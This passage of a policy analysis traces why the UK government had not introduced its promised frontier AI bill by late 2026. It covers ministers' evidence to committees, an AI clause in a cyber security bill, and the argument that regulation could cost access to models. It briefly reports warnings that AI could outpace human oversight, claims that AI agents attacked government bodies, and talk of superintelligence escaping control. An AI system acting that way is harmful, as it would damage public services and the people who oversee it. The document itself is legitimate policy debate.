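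By late 2026 AISI's most prominent public warning was about loss of control. Its directors gave the warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair select committees and question the prime minister. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They reported that companies were already using AI to build their next models. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*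 (The Straits Times, 2026).

AISI published the letter because Burnham had asked it to, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The prime minister wanted this warning heard, and it supported the international agreement he was proposing. An institute with the independence Kyle described could also publish a warning that a prime minister would rather keep quiet.

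## Why the bill did not come, and what ministers said next

By December 2026, two years after Kyle's promise, the government had still not introduced the frontier AI bill. Ministers' answers to MPs grew vaguer, though none seems to have said outright that the government had abandoned the bill. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, then argued on television that such a law could harm Britain.

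### A deadline in the press but not in the transcript

Jackson reported in March 2025 that Kyle had said the previous November he would bring in the legislation within the next year. Repeating this to the Committee on 3 December would have put a deadline on the parliamentary record, but he did not offer one and MPs did not ask. He had also left the bill off his list of goals for the next six months, but that proves little, since a minister who planned to legislate within a year might not expect to have a bill ready in six months.

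Onwurah later told the Guardian that her impression at the time was that the bill was "coming soon". In January 2025 the government said it would first consult on how to cover the most powerful models. A DSIT spokesperson then told the newspaper that the department was "continuing to refine our proposals" and would launch the consultation "in due course", without giving a date.

### Washington, copyright and growth

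Unnamed Labour sources gave the first explanation for the delay, telling the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. That month the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at the AI summit in Paris. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

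Onwurah publicly raised the same suspicion. She said the Committee had asked Lord Vallance, then the science minister, about the missing bill and whether the government was responding to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. In the statement Jackson quotes, DSIT does not mention the United States and says the government still intended to legislate, in a way that would "incentivise innovation and investment".

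The sources were right that no bill would appear before the summer, but that does not confirm the motive they gave. Britain's conduct in Paris fits their account, but would equally fit a government that wanted investment and had decided for itself that regulation might discourage it.

A second explanation appeared in June 2025, when the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also deal with copyright. This would have tied a law for a handful of developers to a much wider dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on books, music and pictures without permission. That dispute was still far from settled six months later, when Kendall told the Committee that three of her four technical working groups on copyright had met and that the government would respond fully by 18 March 2026. A bill that had to wait for copyright could not have appeared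 in 2025, but this cannot explain why the bill was already overdue in February.

Economic growth is the explanation best supported by ministers' own words. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that said little about safety. When Kendall took over from Kyle, she told the Committee that growth was her "No. 1 priority". Jackson also cites a Microsoft estimate that Britain could lose more than £150 billion if it took five years longer to roll out AI. That estimate concerns adoption by ordinary businesses and public services, so it is weak evidence against a law for a few developers. Still, a government that put growth first had little reason to hurry a bill the industry might dislike.

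These explanations are compatible, and ministers may have acted on all of them.

### What Bryant and Kendall told Parliament

On 25 June 2025 an MP asked when Kyle planned to bring forward legislative proposals on AI. Chris Bryant, a junior minister at DSIT, answered for him and said, according to Hansard, that ministers would introduce proposals "as soon as we have" them. An MP hearing this could reasonably have concluded that the department had no proposals yet, although three months earlier it had said it was refining them. Bryant may only have meant that none was ready for Parliament.

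The MP next asked about copyright licensing. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked for an AI safety agency in Britain, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bryant said the government was considering this, among other things. Nobody mentioned the voluntary commitments.

Kendall's hearing on 3 December 2025 was the Committee's next chance to question a technology secretary. The bill came up at question 81 of 83, after the session had passed its scheduled end. Gardner had just asked about AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems work as their makers say. Onwurah then asked Kendall for a yes or no on whether an AI bill would come first. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) records that Kendall preferred to act in "specific areas" over "a big all-encompassing Bill", giving regulatory obstacles to growth and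 the protection of children online as examples. Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no," and moved on to the next subject.

But Kyle had described a narrow bill for frontier developers, not an all-encompassing one. Kendall's reasoning did not rule that out, because it would have been action in a specific area. Her reasoning makes more sense as an answer to the larger bill that the Guardian had described in June. If Kyle did add copyright to the plan, he made it easier for his successor to reject the whole plan as too big.

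Kendall did not present any of this as a change of policy. When Onwurah asked her earlier in the session where her vision differed from Kyle's, Kendall replied that the two were "completely in alignment".

### From specific harms to superintelligence

On 25 February 2026, Onwurah questioned Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about both of Kyle's promises, this time as a guest at the Joint Committee on Human Rights. His answers are in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript that neither he nor the members had yet been able to check.

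Narayan defended an approach based on particular harms. He said that existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that the government would act where it found a gap. His main example was chatbots, some of which fell outside the Online Safety Act. Ministers were seeking powers in another bill to bring them in. Onwurah pointed out that the Committee's predecessor had asked in 2023 for an analysis of all the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan replied that he had "not seen a single look" of that kind. He also could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked for gaps.

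This approach works best for harms that people have already suffered, and is less suited to dangerous abilities in unreleased models, the problem Kyle's bill was meant to address. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system in advance. He named the conditions that data law sets for automated decisions, and said most other regulators check compliance after release. He thought these arrangements, together with AISI's work before release, were "an appropriate starting position".

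Onwurah also asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said that AISI's access to models before release was unmatched in the world, and that he had "seen no reason" to change its institutional design, though he would keep the question under review. He was treating a statutory footing as a way to get better access to models, but Kyle had offered it mainly as protection from ministers, which good access does not provide.

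At the same hearing, Narayan welcomed a shift in international discussion away from "super long-term risk" and towards what people were experiencing now. By the autumn he was talking very differently. Burnham had replaced Starmer and abolished DSIT, and Narayan now attended cabinet. AI agents from American companies had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

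Narayan still resisted a bill. At Labour's conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that could surpass or escape human control. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

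John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating" the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime. The owners of the material can sue the developer, but that does not amount to a ban on training. Breese also writes that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

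Even if Narayan had the law right, the argument would not be a good reason to avoid legislating. Nearly all the companies that Kyle wanted to regulate are foreign, and Britain is exposed because it uses their models. A rule that stopped anyone from training a frontier model in Britain would not require an American company to test the model it sells there.

Narayan explained his position more fully at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but "we won't look to law alone". He began with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills but the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded from this that a government needs expert institutions as well as new laws (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in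 the age of AI*, 2026).

That is sound, but Britain's position with frontier AI is the reverse of the one he described, in which the mills had laws but no inspectors. AISI has more than a hundred technical specialists, but no law requires developers to give them access.

On the same day Narayan told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Sixteen companies had promised much the same at Seoul in 2024. Kyle had said he would make such promises law, but in October 2026 a minister was still asking companies to act voluntarily.

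### A clause in the cyber bill

The government did have the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water and was then in the House of Lords. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement also dated 12 October, Narayan (2026) said ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the bill against cyber-attacks by AI and against loss of control. They were looking at how organisations could report near misses and learn from incidents. He announced no frontier AI bill, but said the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks, which was almost the same argument Kyle had used for legislating.

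A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later, after consulting industry, through secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an Act).

Smith, a critic of the clause, thinks it goes much further. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The bill would reach developers through their customers, because a model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers if an energy company or a data centre relied on the model.

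The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause can have a limited purpose and still give ministers wide powers. If Smith is right about the powers, the clause would in one respect be stronger than the bill Kyle described to Gardner, since Kyle never mentioned inspections or sanctions. But it is also narrower, because it covers a company only if an essential service uses its models, whereas Kyle's bill would have covered companies whose models were among the most powerful. A developer could have a highly dangerous model and stay outside the clause until a hospital or a power company became a customer. The developer would normally have released the model by then, so the clause looks like a poor substitute for a duty to test before release.

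Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which she thought left Parliament about one day to examine it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons later had a separate occasion to consider the Lords' amendments, on 24 November, and four days after that it still described the bill as going through Parliament. Smith's complaint still has force, because the government had promised in early 2025 to hold a public consultation before it legislated on frontier AI. Under the cyber bill, ministers would take the powers first and consult industry about the details afterwards.

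### Would a law cost Britain access?

Reynolds gave the clearest case against a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He added that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

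His argument depends on three claims: that Britain needs these models, that it cannot replace them, and that their owners might withhold them if it regulated. The first is easy to support. Narayan told MPs that in two government pilots, frontier AI helped officials find and address 1,352 weaknesses in software belonging to 18 departments. If attackers have the best models and defenders do not, public services become less safe. The second claim is also fairly well supported for now, because Britain's only general-purpose frontier developer, Google DeepMind, is American-owned.

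The evidence for the third is thinner. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared when companies released models in different places. Compared with the United States, they delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The difference is only four percentage points, although the EU has a comprehensive AI Act and Britain has no frontier AI law. This suggests that regulation delays or prevents some releases but falls far short of causing a general loss of access. A single missing model could still matter a great deal if it was the best one for finding software flaws, and the comparison cannot show how companies would react to a British law that let officials block a release.

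Reynolds's warning also conflates the ability of British businesses and public bodies to buy a model once it is on sale with AISI's chance to test it beforehand. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. But AISI had already lost that access for a time at the White House's request, without any new British law. Narayan said in October that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and Washington to retain it. Keeping the arrangement voluntary avoids provoking anyone, but it gives Britain no legal claim to early access if the companies or the White House change their minds.

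Reynolds claimed that no single country could pass such a law. Byrne, whose committee published *Guardrails for growth*, takes the opposite view and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain can decide what a company in California may sell to British customers, as it does with medicines and cars, even though it cannot control what the company builds there. The main uncertainty is whether the company would accept the terms or stop selling in Britain.

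Byrne's argument is weaker for models that anyone can download. Narayan said in October that these make it "impossible to be an isolated island". A rule about sales would do little to stop people in Britain from using a free model that a foreign developer had put online.

Parliament could write a law that reduced the risk Reynolds described. Kyle's phrase to the Lords, "the relevant safety institute", could allow American developers to satisfy British law with a test by an American agency. They would then have less reason to stay away, although Britain would depend on the quality of that agency's work. A law that only held companies to their existing promises would also give them less reason to leave than one that allowed officials to stop a release. Reynolds's objection is therefore weakest against the version of the bill Kyle described to MPs.

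The government prefers to seek agreement abroad. Burnham wants a "new global code" on AI to follow Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. There is a good case for common rules, since companies could not escape them by choosing another country. But governments have been slow to implement existing agreements. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first legally binding international agreement on the subject, in 2024. In February 2026 Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that neither Britain nor any other signatory had ratified it. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to ratification but said it involved extensive work. A new global code would also need a domestic law before it could bind companies in Britain.
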